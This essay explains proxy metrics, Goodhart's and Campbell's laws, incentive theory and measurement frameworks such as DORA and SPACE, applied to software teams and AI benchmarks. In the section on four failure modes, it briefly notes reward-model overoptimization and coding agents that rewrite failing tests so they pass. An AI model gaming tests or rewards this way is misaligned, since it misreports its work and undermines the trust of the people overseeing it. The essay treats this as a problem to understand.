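# Metrics that reward apparent progress over real value in software engineering and AI evaluation

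## How a measure comes apart from what it stands for

A proxy measure is a number that people use in place of something harder to measure. Software companies judge engineers by proxies such as lines of code written, changes accepted and bugs closed. AI developers judge models by their scores on standard tests and their places in public rankings. Both aim for delivered value, the benefit that someone wanted from the work, such as software that people use or a finished task that a client accepts. Once pay, rank or reputation depends on a proxy, it becomes a target and can rise while delivered value stays flat or falls. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s. AI researchers have since taken up their work, because training a model largely consists of optimizing a number as far as possible.

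### Why both fields use proxies

Software has no standard unit of output like a factory's widgets. *Defining Productivity*, a lesson on how to study programmers, gives several reasons why its output is hard to count. A ten-line repair may be worth more than a thousand-line feature. Much of the job is reading, reviewing and helping colleagues, which leaves little to count. The effects of the work also arrive late, since a decision today may change the number of defects six months from now. The lesson cites a field study that followed 20 developers for two weeks and found that coding took up roughly a quarter of the working day, so a manager who counts code ignores most of the day.

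Managers count code because the counts are easy to collect and always available. Most of these counts are activity metrics, which measure what engineers do rather than what results from it. The classic example is lines of code. Others are commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (changes proposed for review, which are merged into the shared code if reviewers accept them). A recent addition is the number of tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write and that their providers charge for. According to the newsletter *Stop reading engineering metrics like a balance sheet* (2026), the writer Gergely Orosz has tracked a trend of measuring AI-assisted productivity by the number of tokens generated at Meta, Microsoft and other large companies.

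Nobody can observe an AI model's ability directly either, so developers test the model on tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. A grader, which can be a program that runs tests, another AI model, or a person, decides whether the model solved each task. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls public benchmarks the primary instrument for tracking AI progress. One of the best known is MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. When it came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, compared with about 90 percent for human experts. Models have since closed that gap, but the score alone can't show whether they gained expertise in the 57 subjects.

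The computer science researchers who took part in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) recognised that fixed benchmarks encourage gaming and that anyone determined enough can manipulate a vote-based ranking. They still used leaderboards as "weak priors" to shortlist models.

Better design would narrow the gap between a proxy and its goal but not close it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces the gap to limits of time, resources and information. A journal editor would like to know whether a study will replicate, but can't find out before deciding whether to accept it. A test can include only a limited number of questions. The paper also argues that any proxy becomes a target wherever people compete on it. This would apply to engineers competing for promotion and AI companies competing for customers.

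### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart came upon the law that bears his name while advising the Bank of England. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money (the amount people hold) followed reliably from incomes and interest rates. He estimated an equation showing that it did in the data up to 1970, and the Bank used this result as one argument for replacing its direct limits on lending with control through interest rates. The equation broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973, lending and broad money (a total that includes interest-bearing bank deposits) grew far faster than it predicted.

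Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of regime. Once the old limits were gone, banks competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, and the deposits increased the total that the Bank was watching. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, remained predictable. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the measure that the central bank preferred almost always failed worst. Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper, which Goodhart (1984) reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management*. In its original form, the law is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

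The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

Meanwhile, the American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a related conclusion from studying social programmes. Campbell's law appears in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979), and he counted it as two laws. The more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. That use will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The reprint, Campbell (2011), illustrates both with police departments whose superiors judged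 them by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could improve the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Worse, the practice distorted sentencing, because a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed.

Goodhart's law concerns how informative a number is, while Campbell's law concerns what people do under pressure and the damage to the work itself. Goodhart's equation could fail even if no bank cheated. The blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* quotes Cat Hicks as saying that people in the tech industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. That seems right for engineers who pad their commit counts, but "Goodhart's law" is now commonly used for both.

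### Four ways a proxy fails

Because the term "Goodhart's law" covers many different failures, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four kinds by mechanism. It defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation.

Selecting on an imperfect measure is enough to cause *regressional* failure. If a manager picks the team with the most merged pull requests this quarter, that team is probably good, but it probably also had an easy batch of work. Similarly, if a customer buys the model with the top score on a benchmark of a few hundred questions, that model is likely strong but also a little lucky in the questions it got. The more models were compared, the more luck the top score is likely to reflect. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable because any inexact measure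 has it.

In *extremal* failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops doing so far outside it. One example is test coverage, the share of a program's code that its automated tests run. Going from 30 to 70 percent usually means testing logic that could break, but a team that must reach 100 percent ends up testing lines that can hardly fail. For AI, the standard case is the reward model, a model that predicts how people would rate an answer and that developers use to train other models. It learned from ordinary answers, and hard training against it can push a model towards very different ones, for which its predictions are unreliable. One result, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is long, confident answers that score highly but are factually wrong. Earlier data may give no warning of extremal failure, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it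 harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Suppose careful engineers commit often because they work in small steps. If a manager then orders everyone to commit daily, the number of commits will rise, but the engineers will not become more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in AI, where a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting hard for high scores from that model then makes answers longer without improving them.

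The last kind of failure is *adversarial*, in which another party manipulates the proxy for its own aims. An engineer might close bug reports without fixing the bugs. An AI company might train its model on questions from a public benchmark, or publish only favourable results. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) observes that a score then increasingly measures the optimisation process itself. The other party can also be the AI system. For example, a coding agent that has to make failing tests pass may rewrite the tests. The 2022 work on reward models excluded this possibility from its experiments because its models were too weak to try it, but current agents are strong enough.

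The four variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note. With a test coverage target, for example, covering the last few percent of the code is worth less no matter who writes the tests, and an engineer who only wants to meet the target will write trivial tests from the start.

### A shortfall without any cheating

Regressional failure is the easiest to underestimate, and a small calculation shows its size. Let a team's measured score P be the sum of its true value V and an error E:

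P = V + E

Suppose a team's value V and the error E in its score are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A team with V = 0 is average, and a team with V = 1 is one standard deviation better than average. E covers everything in the score unrelated to value, such as the effect of easy tasks or a quiet month.

Now a team scores 4. V and E have the same distribution, so their expected sizes given P are equal. Those sizes add up to P, so each is P/2, and we should expect 2 of the team's 4 points to be value.

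More generally, when V and E follow bell curves, the expected value of V is P × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). If both variances are 1, the expected value is half of P. If the error's variance were 3, it would be a quarter of P. With both variances at 1, about two-thirds of teams scoring 4 would have true values between 1.3 and 2.7.

Nobody in this example has cheated or changed what they do. The shortfall arises only because we are looking at a high score, and high scores tend to include lucky errors. Low scores tend to include unlucky ones, so a team scoring −4 has an expected value of −2. The ranking still holds on average. A team scoring 4 has an expected value of 2 and a team scoring 3 has an expected value of 1.5, so a manager who must choose between them should still choose the higher score. Strathern's sentence is too strong for this case, because the measure still helps identify the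 better team even though it is a poor guide to the size of the difference.

That reassurance depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same kind of sum, a goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normal. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, a higher measure goes with a lower true value among the top scores. Lines of code could plausibly behave like this. One automatically generated file can add 50,000 lines, and whoever added it will probably top the list that month.

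Deliberate gaming adds another term, G, for the points that a team gains by working on the score alone, so that P = V + E + G. If 2 of the team's 4 points come from gaming, value and error account for only the other 2, and the expected value drops to 1. A manager who knows about luck but not about gaming will still halve the full score and estimate 2. If every team added the same 2 points, the manager could simply subtract them. In practice, some teams game more than others and don't disclose it, so gaming can also change how the teams rank. Gaming also takes time away from the work, a trade-off that economists have modelled as divided effort, so V itself may fall.

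### Noisy, gamed, or the wrong thing

People tend to call a metric "broken" for any of three different faults, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces the chance error in a noisy measure. If a team's true value is steady and its errors are independent from one quarter to the next, averaging four quarters cuts the error variance by three-fourths. The fraction of the score to credit as true value then rises from one-half to four-fifths, so an average score of 4 implies an expected true value of 3.2.

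Repeated measurement doesn't correct a gamed score, because the gaming recurs every quarter. If gaming adds 2 points to each score, the team that averages 4 has an expected value of 1.6, but the manager now computes 3.2. The manager's error has grown from 1 point to 1.6 because more data has given more reason to trust the score. A check that nobody has prepared for, such as an audit or a new set of test questions, can help.

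A measure can also be accurate and honestly reported but measure the wrong thing. *Defining Productivity* recounts that Apple tracked its programmers' lines of code in the early 1980s. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the company's QuickDraw graphics library, replaced 2,000 lines with a shorter, faster algorithm and put −2000 on his timesheet. The count was accurate but had little construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its users say it measures. Gaming can also help turn a fair benchmark into a measure of the wrong thing. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that an influential benchmark may come to measure familiarity with its own structure, as a school exam does when teachers teach to the test.

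*Defining Productivity* describes a hypothetical manager who reports that productivity rose 20 percent after the team adopted an AI coding assistant, measured by pull requests merged per week. This claim could have three problems at once. The team may have had a few good weeks, or something else may have changed at the same time, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. Engineers who knew what the manager was counting may have split their work into smaller pull requests. Even if the rise is real and nobody inflated the count, more merged changes may not mean more value for the software's users.

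Views on what to do fall into roughly three groups. One is that employers should stop tying rewards to numbers, because the rewards give people a reason to game measures that are imperfect but useful. Another is that targets are worth keeping but should be better designed, with several measures that check one another and tests that are hard to game. The third is that proxies should be dropped, and that teams and AI models should be judged by the results they deliver, such as software that works in use or a job that a client accepts and pays for.

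## The case against rewarding people by numbers

Most people who argue against rewarding employees by numbers do not object to measurement itself. V. F. Ridgway made an early version of the argument in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956). Ridgway called quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" in a passage quoted in Chief Executive's *What Gets Measured Gets Prioritized*. But Ridgway thought managers relied on them too heavily and knew too little about their effects.

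In one case from Ridgway's article, as summarized by James Martin of the University of South Florida, a public employment agency judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. They held many, but an interview does little for an unemployed person unless somebody also contacts employers, and the agency didn't count that work. Adding a second measure might not have helped. Ridgway described harm from single measures, from sets of several measures and from composites that merge several into one score. With several targets, employees have to guess how to trade one off against another, while a composite sets the trade-off using weights that may not suit the job.

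Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known name in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities, for example, hope professors will teach well but promote them for publishing research. A professor who neglects teaching is responding sensibly to those rewards, so Kerr blamed the reward system rather than the professor's character. A software company that hopes for reliable code but promotes whoever ships the most features makes the same mistake.

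The historian Jerry Muller extended the complaint to hospitals, schools, police forces and businesses in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He criticises "metric fixation", the belief that numbers can replace experienced judgement and that tying rewards and penalties to those numbers is the best way to motivate people. Some surgeons whose success rates affect their standing turn away the most difficult patients. An essay version of the argument on an LSE blog adds that companies cut long-term research and staff training to protect the quarterly report. Replacing an ageing component or teaching a junior colleague is similar work in software, because it takes time this quarter and the benefits come later.

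### How a bonus draws effort away from uncounted work

Cases like these don't settle whether careless managers or the incentive itself was to blame. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the incentive alone can cause the problem. Economic theory at the time mostly gave a worker one task and predicted far more performance pay than companies offered, so they modeled a worker with two tasks.

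Suppose an engineer spends *a* hours on work that the company counts, such as merged pull requests, and *b* hours on work it doesn't count, such as reviewing colleagues' code. The company sees only a noisy signal of the counted work and pays a salary plus a bonus:

pay = salary + k × (a + noise)

The bonus rate is k. Both kinds of work are equally tiring per hour, so how tired the engineer gets depends only on the total, a + b. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without a bonus, which is realistic for most salaried jobs.

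If the bonus k is zero, both kinds of work pay the same and take the same effort, so the engineer will divide the hours however the manager asks. If k is above zero, only counted work earns a bonus, though both kinds still take the same effort, so the engineer spends every hour on counted work. When the job is worthless without some uncounted work, any bonus destroys its value, and the best contract is a flat salary. This holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

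An example shows how the damage builds up. Suppose someone divides ten hours between two kinds of work, spending a hours on one and b hours on the other, and the value of the result is the square root of a × b. The result is then worth nothing if either kind of work is missing.

| Counted hours (a) | Uncounted hours (b) | Value | Change in count | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | – | – |
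| 6 | 4 | 4.9 | +20% | −2% |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 | +40% | −8% |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 | +60% | −20% |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 | +80% | −40% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | +100% | −100% |

When the engineer moves the first hour from uncounted to counted work, the count rises 20 percent and value falls 2 percent. A manager who reviews the scheme at this stage will see the gain but is unlikely to notice the loss. By the time the engineer spends 9 hours on counted work and 1 on uncounted work, the count is up 80 percent and value is down 40 percent.

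Longer hours are a poor remedy. With only one hour of uncounted work, the engineer would need 25 counted hours to get back to a value of 5. But if the engineer had started with 2 counted hours and 8 uncounted, a shift to 5 and 5 would have raised the value from 4 to 5. A push towards counted work can therefore help when people have neglected it, but it is difficult to stop the push halfway, and in this simple model it always goes further.

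Real work is less stark, because an extra hour on one task rarely displaces exactly one hour on another. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula allows for this. For an exact measure, it reduces to

k = Vₐ − s × V_b

Here Vₐ is the value of one more counted hour, V_b is the value of one more uncounted hour, and s is the number of uncounted hours that each extra counted hour displaces. The right bonus is the value of the extra counted hour minus the value of the uncounted hours it displaces. In the example, both kinds of hour are worth 5 and each extra counted hour displaces one uncounted hour (s = 1), so the bonus should be zero. Any positive bonus should be smaller still if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

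The formula can also favour a bonus. If counted work makes uncounted work easier, s is negative and the company should pay more than the counted work alone is worth. Whether numerical rewards harm a software team therefore depends partly on whether merging more changes leaves engineers less time for review and design or makes that work easier. The critics assume it leaves less time. That seems right for an engineer with a full week, but it is an assumption about the job that the model doesn't prove.

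Holmstrom and Milgrom cite business practices that fit their account. Fast-food chains franchise some outlets to operators who pay royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest. Managers of nearly identical chain-owned outlets typically get no explicit bonus based on profit or sales. The difference makes sense if owning the long-term value of the business gives franchisees a reason to protect it that a salaried manager on commission would lack. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents.

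This evidence is only suggestive, because Holmstrom and Milgrom presented the examples together with the theory, and other explanations are possible. In another of their examples, home renovation contracts rarely include bonuses for finishing on time. They note that this could be because homeowners often change the design midway, which would void such a clause.

Their remedy is to redesign jobs as well as pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, on a salary. This would be awkward in software, where the person who writes a change usually also has to design it carefully.

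### Five programming teams with five goals

Gerald Weinberg and E. L. Schulman had already observed something similar among programmers. In *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming* (1974), they gave five teams the same program to write and told each to put a different goal first: the fewest hours, the fewest statements, the least memory, the clearest program or the clearest output. They then ranked every team on all five goals.

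Four of the five teams came first on their own goal. The team that aimed for the clearest program came second to the team that aimed for the clearest output. Three of the four winners also came last on other measures. The team that minimised hours wrote the least clear program, the team that minimised memory took the longest, and the team with the clearest output wrote the most statements and used the most memory.

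Because each goal went to only one team, the experiment can't separate a goal's effect from a team's talents. Luck is a poor explanation, though. If every team had an equal chance of winning each ranking, and the rankings were unrelated, four or more teams would rank first on their assigned goals less than 1 percent of the time.

Weinberg later drew a fairly optimistic lesson from the experiments. In the introduction to a Dorset House book on software requirements, Weinberg and Donald Gause write that the experiments convinced them that buyers often fail to tell programmers clearly what they want. On this reading, programmers are good at meeting a goal once somebody states it. This gives the critics only limited support, because it is also an argument for choosing goals carefully. Their stronger evidence is that the teams tended to do badly on whatever their goal left out, and that an instruction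 produced this pattern without a bonus scheme.

### Measuring to learn and measuring to motivate

Keeping the measurements but dropping the rewards is a compromise that is harder than it sounds, as Austin (1996) explained in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*. Austin interviewed eight experts on software measurement and built an economic model at a time when performance pay was spreading. The share of US companies offering variable pay to all salaried employees rose from 47 percent in 1988 to 68 percent in 1993.

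Austin divides measurement by its purpose. *Motivational* measurement is meant to change what people do, usually by linking a number to pay or promotion. *Informational* measurement is meant to help managers learn. They can use it to improve a process, as when the engineer Frederick Taylor found that labourers moved more weight in a day if they didn't lift the maximum each time. They can also use it to coordinate work, as when a print shop tracks its paper stock to avoid running out. Informational measurement should not change behaviour, because the figures describe normal work only if people act as they would without being measured.

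A measurement collected for one purpose can later be used for another. A manager who knows how far a software project is behind schedule can use that figure to decide who gets a raise, how to improve the next project, or whether to add staff to this one. Whoever sets up the measurement can promise not to use it for raises, but can't bind a future boss. Engineers know this, so they protect themselves, for example by reporting a task as nearly finished when it isn't. That makes the figure less reliable for planning as well.

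Managers often compare their measurements to the instruments in an aircraft cockpit. Austin suggests adding gremlins to this picture. They operate the wing flaps and fuel flow, and they also control the readings because they are afraid of being replaced. Such a plane could fly into a mountain while its instruments showed steady progress.

The distinction also applies to AI benchmarks. A developer who runs a private test to find a model's weaknesses is measuring for information. If the company later publishes the score in a launch announcement, the team that trains the next model will know that the same test has become a target.

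Austin allows two ways to avoid distortion. An organization can have a culture in which using measurements to judge people is unthinkable, or it can observe everything that matters, which Austin calls full supervision. In the worked example, a company that could see both a and b could pay for the square root of a × b, and the engineer would choose 5 and 5. Distortion occurs under partial supervision, when managers measure some of the critical parts of a job and miss others. Managers tend to mistake this for full supervision. Full supervision of a programmer would have to include measuring the quality of a design and the usefulness of advice to colleagues, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all.

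The argument persuaded some people who had promoted measurement. The software consultant Tom DeMarco wrote in 1982 that "You can't control what you can't measure." He later co-wrote the foreword to Austin's book, which describes dysfunction as the rule rather than the exception. According to Maestro AI's *The Measurement Problem in Software Engineering*, he withdrew the maxim 27 years after coining it.

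Later work on surrogation, the habit of treating a metric as if it were the strategy it represents, gives Austin some support. Harris and Tayler, whose advice Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) summarises, write that the mere presence of a metric induces some surrogation even without pay attached. Removing bonuses may therefore not fully restore an accurate measure. But the amount of distortion matters, and Austin's reasoning shows only that people have a motive to distort informational figures, not how much they do so when little is at stake. A slightly distorted schedule may still be much better for planning than no schedule.

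### Costs that rise with precision and consequences

Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, treats measuring engineers as a trade-off in the newsletter *Tidy First?*. Companies measure engineers to reduce wasted effort. They can measure nothing, run surveys, or collect increasingly detailed metrics. In the usual view, each increase in precision brings a smaller gain and a little more overhead, so a sensible company stops somewhere in the middle.

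Beck thinks this picture overstates the gains and misses most of the costs. The gains have a ceiling because the organisation already works to some extent, and once it removes one bottleneck, another one limits its output. As for the costs, overhead is only the first:

net benefit = waste removed − overhead − gaming − lost collaboration

People start gaming metrics as soon as the metrics have consequences. *How to Be Wrong*, a lesson on mistakes in productivity studies, points out that engineers will split tickets if their managers count them. Gaming takes up working time and makes the data less valuable. Detecting it takes further effort, because people who game a metric try to hide it.

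Collaboration suffers as measurement becomes more precise and departments' incentives diverge. An engineer who helps another team may make that team look better by comparison, so the teams stop doing work they would once have done together. This loss doesn't appear in any budget. Executives notice only that engineering seems slow, and they may respond by asking for more measurement, which makes the problem worse.

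Beck makes an exception for engineers who measure their own work. They want to improve and would gain nothing by fooling themselves, so the last two drawbacks disappear. This is Austin's informational measurement in its safest form, because only the person who collects the number uses it. Beck drew his curves without data, and he invites readers to draw their own. His curves show how a measurement programme could do more harm than good, but a company would need evidence about its own engineers to know whether it had reached that point.

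Beck also admits that executives have a legitimate need to know what the company gets for its money. He imagines a board meeting at which sales and engineering both ask for more money. Sales can say that each salesperson costs $500,000 and brings in $1 million, so an extra $20 million will produce $40 million in revenue. Engineering talks vaguely about technical debt, the future cost of past shortcuts in the code. Consultants such as McKinsey offer productivity metrics to meet the executives' need. Beck's alternative is "Listening & thinking". The best executives he has worked with used data, but they also talked regularly to a varied group of engineers, who could tell them where incentives had gone wrong.

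### Office politics as the alternative

A company that stops using metrics still has to hand out promotions and budgets. If numbers don't decide who gets them, impressions will, and people can game those too. An engineer can volunteer for whichever project the vice president is following, or present work that others did. A count at least applies the same rule to a quiet engineer and a self-promoter, and both can see the rule.

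The objection is serious because it follows from the critics' own reasoning. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, engineers will shift their effort towards seeming impressive if the company rewards them for how impressive they seem to the boss, rather than for the number of merged pull requests. A flat salary works in the model because engineers gain nothing by favouring one kind of work, but a contest for promotion gives them a reason to do so again. Kerr also listed an overemphasis on highly visible behaviour among the causes of misdirected rewards, along with managers' fascination with "objective" criteria.

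The judgment of someone who knows the work is harder to game than a count. A manager who reads the code and talks to several members of a team will hear who fixed the difficult bug and who only presented the fix. Austin argues more broadly that "trust, honesty, and good intention are more efficient in many social contexts" than checking up on people. But he recognizes that managers have to build trust, and his book has a chapter on situations that suit neither trust nor measurement.

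The critics can also reply that companies should tie smaller rewards to impressions as well as to numbers. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. They cite the economist Edward Lazear's argument that pay should differ less between workers where cooperation is important. Smaller gaps in pay would give workers less to gain from politics, just as smaller bonuses give them less to gain from splitting tickets. But the company would also lose some of its power to reward and keep its best engineers.

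These replies are convincing for a team whose manager can follow the work closely, but weaker for a company with thousands of engineers, where the executives who set budgets have met only a few of them. Beck warns that an executive who relies solely on charts is at the mercy of whoever makes them. Relying on a few trusted colleagues creates much the same problem, because they also have their own interests and can choose what to report.

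## The case for well-built measures as targets

Supporters of targets accept most of the critics' examples but blame the choice of measure. An employment agency that counts interviews could count job placements as well. Supporters also argue that a published number is easier to check than what executives hear from a few trusted colleagues, because anyone can inspect the number, find its weakness and propose a better one. On this view, designers should make honest work the easiest way to raise the score.

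Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) describes a company where a measure worked well as a target. In the mid-1990s Safelite, which replaces car windscreens in the United States, switched its installers from hourly pay to a payment per windscreen. Output per worker rose 44 percent. Lazear attributed about half of the rise to the same people producing more, and much of the rest to changes in who worked there. The obvious way to cheat was to rush, but installers had to redo faulty jobs on their own time. Software is a harder case because a bad design decision may take years to cause trouble and usually has several authors, whereas a badly fitted windscreen shows up quickly and the company knows who fitted it.

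### Pairing speed with stability

The best-known attempt to build such measures for software comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses five measures. Three measure throughput, or how quickly teams deploy changes (release them to users), and two measure instability, or how often those changes go wrong.

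| Measure | Group | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Throughput | Time from committing a change to running it in production |
| Deployment frequency | Throughput | Deployments in a given period |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Throughput | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate repair |
| Change fail rate | Instability | Share of deployments that need immediate repair |
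| Rework rate | Instability | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident |

If a company rewards deployment frequency alone, a team can raise it by skipping tests. If the company also tracks the change fail rate, skipping tests will probably make that rate worse. A team that cares only about failures can avoid them by hardly deploying at all, but that lowers its deployment frequency. To improve both measures, the team has to do something useful, such as automating its tests or making smaller changes that are easier to check.

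Pairing measures partly answers Holmstrom and Milgrom, because the second measure counts some of the work that the first leaves out. Other work, such as advising a junior colleague, still goes uncounted.

Pairing also has a loophole, because both instability measures are ratios. Suppose a team makes 20 deployments a month and 4 fail, for a change fail rate of 20 percent. The team then adds 20 trivial deployments, such as corrections to menu wording, and none fail. Deployment frequency doubles and the fail rate halves to 10 percent, but users still suffer four failures a month. A company could close this loophole by also counting failures, but it would have to anticipate the trick before its engineers used it.

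DORA itself advises against using its measures as targets. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, warns in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* that an order such as "Every application must deploy multiple times per day by year's end" makes gaming more likely. He recommends using several measures with some tension between them, and comparing an application with its own past rather than competing with other teams. Forrester's *Wielding The Double-Edged Sword Of Software Engineering Insights* similarly argues that metrics help engineers find bottlenecks, but that rewards and punishments usually focus their attention on the wrong things.

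The measures have also changed repeatedly. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, recounts that the researchers left the change fail rate out of their definition of performance in the first study, in 2014, because it did not correlate well enough with the other measures. They paired throughput with stability a year later. In 2023 they redefined recovery time to exclude failures that a software change hadn't caused, such as a data centre outage, and in 2024 they added the rework rate. Supporters can fairly call these changes maintenance, since a target keeps its loopholes unless someone revises it. But every revision makes it harder to compare scores from year to year.

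AI coding tools have made the pairing harder to rely on. LeadDev's *The 8 software engineering metrics AI broke* (2026) argues that deployment frequency now reflects the use of AI tools, because one engineer with an AI agent can ship many changes while the team's testing stays the same. The article makes a similar but less convincing argument about lead time. DORA measures lead time from when an engineer commits a change, so the hours an agent saves in writing the code don't count, and a growing queue for review would make lead time longer. But a team can shorten it by skipping review. One executive quoted by LeadDev has seen this happen, and more defects then reached users, which is a reason to distrust speed measures on their own. LeadDev still trusts the share of bugs that escape into production, which serves much the same purpose as DORA's change fail rate.

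### What the DORA surveys show about cause

For its 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals that June and July. It sorted them into seven groups by their answers. The two groups that did well on both throughput and stability made up about 40 percent of the sample. DORA takes this as powerful evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth.

The survey shows that teams can be both fast and stable, but not that a given team can speed up without breaking things. Teams with good automated tests may be faster and more stable than others, yet any one of them might still cause more failures if its manager demanded twice as many deployments next month. A team's tools and habits are mostly fixed in the short run, so the relevant comparison is between the same team before and after it is given a target.

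DORA's results on AI look more like a trade-off. In 2024, it estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent higher instability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. DORA then checked whether AI adoption reduced the harm from instability, for instance by helping teams repair failures faster, and found no evidence that it did. These results support pairing the two measures, because a company that tracked only throughput in 2025 would have recorded a success and missed the instability.

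It is less certain that better delivery *causes* better business results. Respondents estimate their own lead times from ranges such as "between one day and one week", and they also rate their own products and organisations. People who are happy at work may answer all of these questions generously, which would produce a correlation even if delivery made no difference. Profitable companies can also afford better tools, so business success could cause fast delivery. DORA maps what it thinks causes what and adjusts for the factors on the map, such as the respondent's experience. It cannot adjust for factors the map omits, so it calls its estimates "principled comparisons".

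Delivery scores and product quality don't always match in DORA's own data. About 7 percent of respondents had low throughput and high instability but strong product performance, and another 15 percent reported good products and slow delivery. A throughput target would push both groups to change, though their users may have no complaint. A quarterly productivity target would also penalise teams that had recently adopted AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a DORA report from May 2026 describes a dip in productivity for one to three months after a company adopts AI, before output climbs.

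### Several kinds of measure at once

*Defining Productivity* points out that even a team with excellent delivery scores can build the wrong product. Nicole Forsgren, one of the researchers behind DORA, proposed a broader approach with Margaret-Anne Storey, Chandra Maddila and colleagues in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021). SPACE stands for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Managers choose their own metrics, but the paper recommends covering at least three of these dimensions and including at least one measure that comes from asking people, such as a survey.

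A manager could measure code review by counting the reviews each engineer completes, which is activity, and timing how long changes wait for a review, which is efficiency. An engineer who approves everything unread will score very well on both. If the manager also asks colleagues whether the reviews helped them, the same engineer will score much worse. To score well on all three, an engineer has to give quick, frequent and helpful reviews, which is what the manager wants.

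The survey matters because its errors differ from those of automatic records. DORA notes that automatic records give detailed, standardised data at scale once a company has connected its tools. But they aren't objective, because they depend on how the tools log the work and how people interpret the results. Surveys can cover things that tools don't record, though people misremember and give the answers they think others want. When a survey and automatic records agree, a manager has more reason to believe them than when two counts from the same system agree.

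Measuring several dimensions, as SPACE does, offers less protection if something pushes them all in the same direction, and AI may be doing so. LeadDev argues that engineers feel more satisfied and less interrupted when an agent handles the tedious work, whether or not the result is good. Developers can also misjudge their own efficiency. DORA cites a study by the research organisation METR in which AI tools slowed developers by 19 percent while the developers believed they had become 20 percent more efficient. SPACE also leaves open how to weigh one dimension against another, a difficulty Ridgway raised in 1956, so someone still has to decide whether a happier team with slower reviews has improved.

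### The dispute over McKinsey's proposal

In August 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey published *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, which proposed adding measures to DORA and SPACE. These included a score for each engineer's skills, an analysis of individuals' contributions to the team's list of tasks, and the split between "inner loop" work, such as writing and testing code, and "outer loop" work, such as meetings and deployment. McKinsey reported that nearly 20 companies had used the approach, with early results that included 20 to 30 percent fewer customer-reported defects. The article described no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from measuring.

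Kent Beck and Gergely Orosz replied within weeks in *Measuring developer productivity? A response to McKinsey* (2023). They described software work as a chain in which engineers' effort produces an output, such as a new feature. A resulting change in customers' behavior is an outcome, and the value that flows back to the company, such as revenue, is the impact. Effort is the easiest of these to measure, but measuring it does the most to distort how people work. Beck and Orosz classed McKinsey's new measures as measures of effort or output.

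Beck also said that when he worked at Facebook, the company surveyed its engineers about how they felt, and for a while the answers were useful. Then it condensed them into a single score, which began to appear in performance reviews. Directors eventually pressed managers for better results, and managers offered engineers good reviews in return for high scores. This is a problem for using SPACE as a target, because its surveys were supposed to be safe from the corrupting effect of counts. An anonymous survey might have stayed useful longer, though a manager can pressure a whole team without knowing who answered what.

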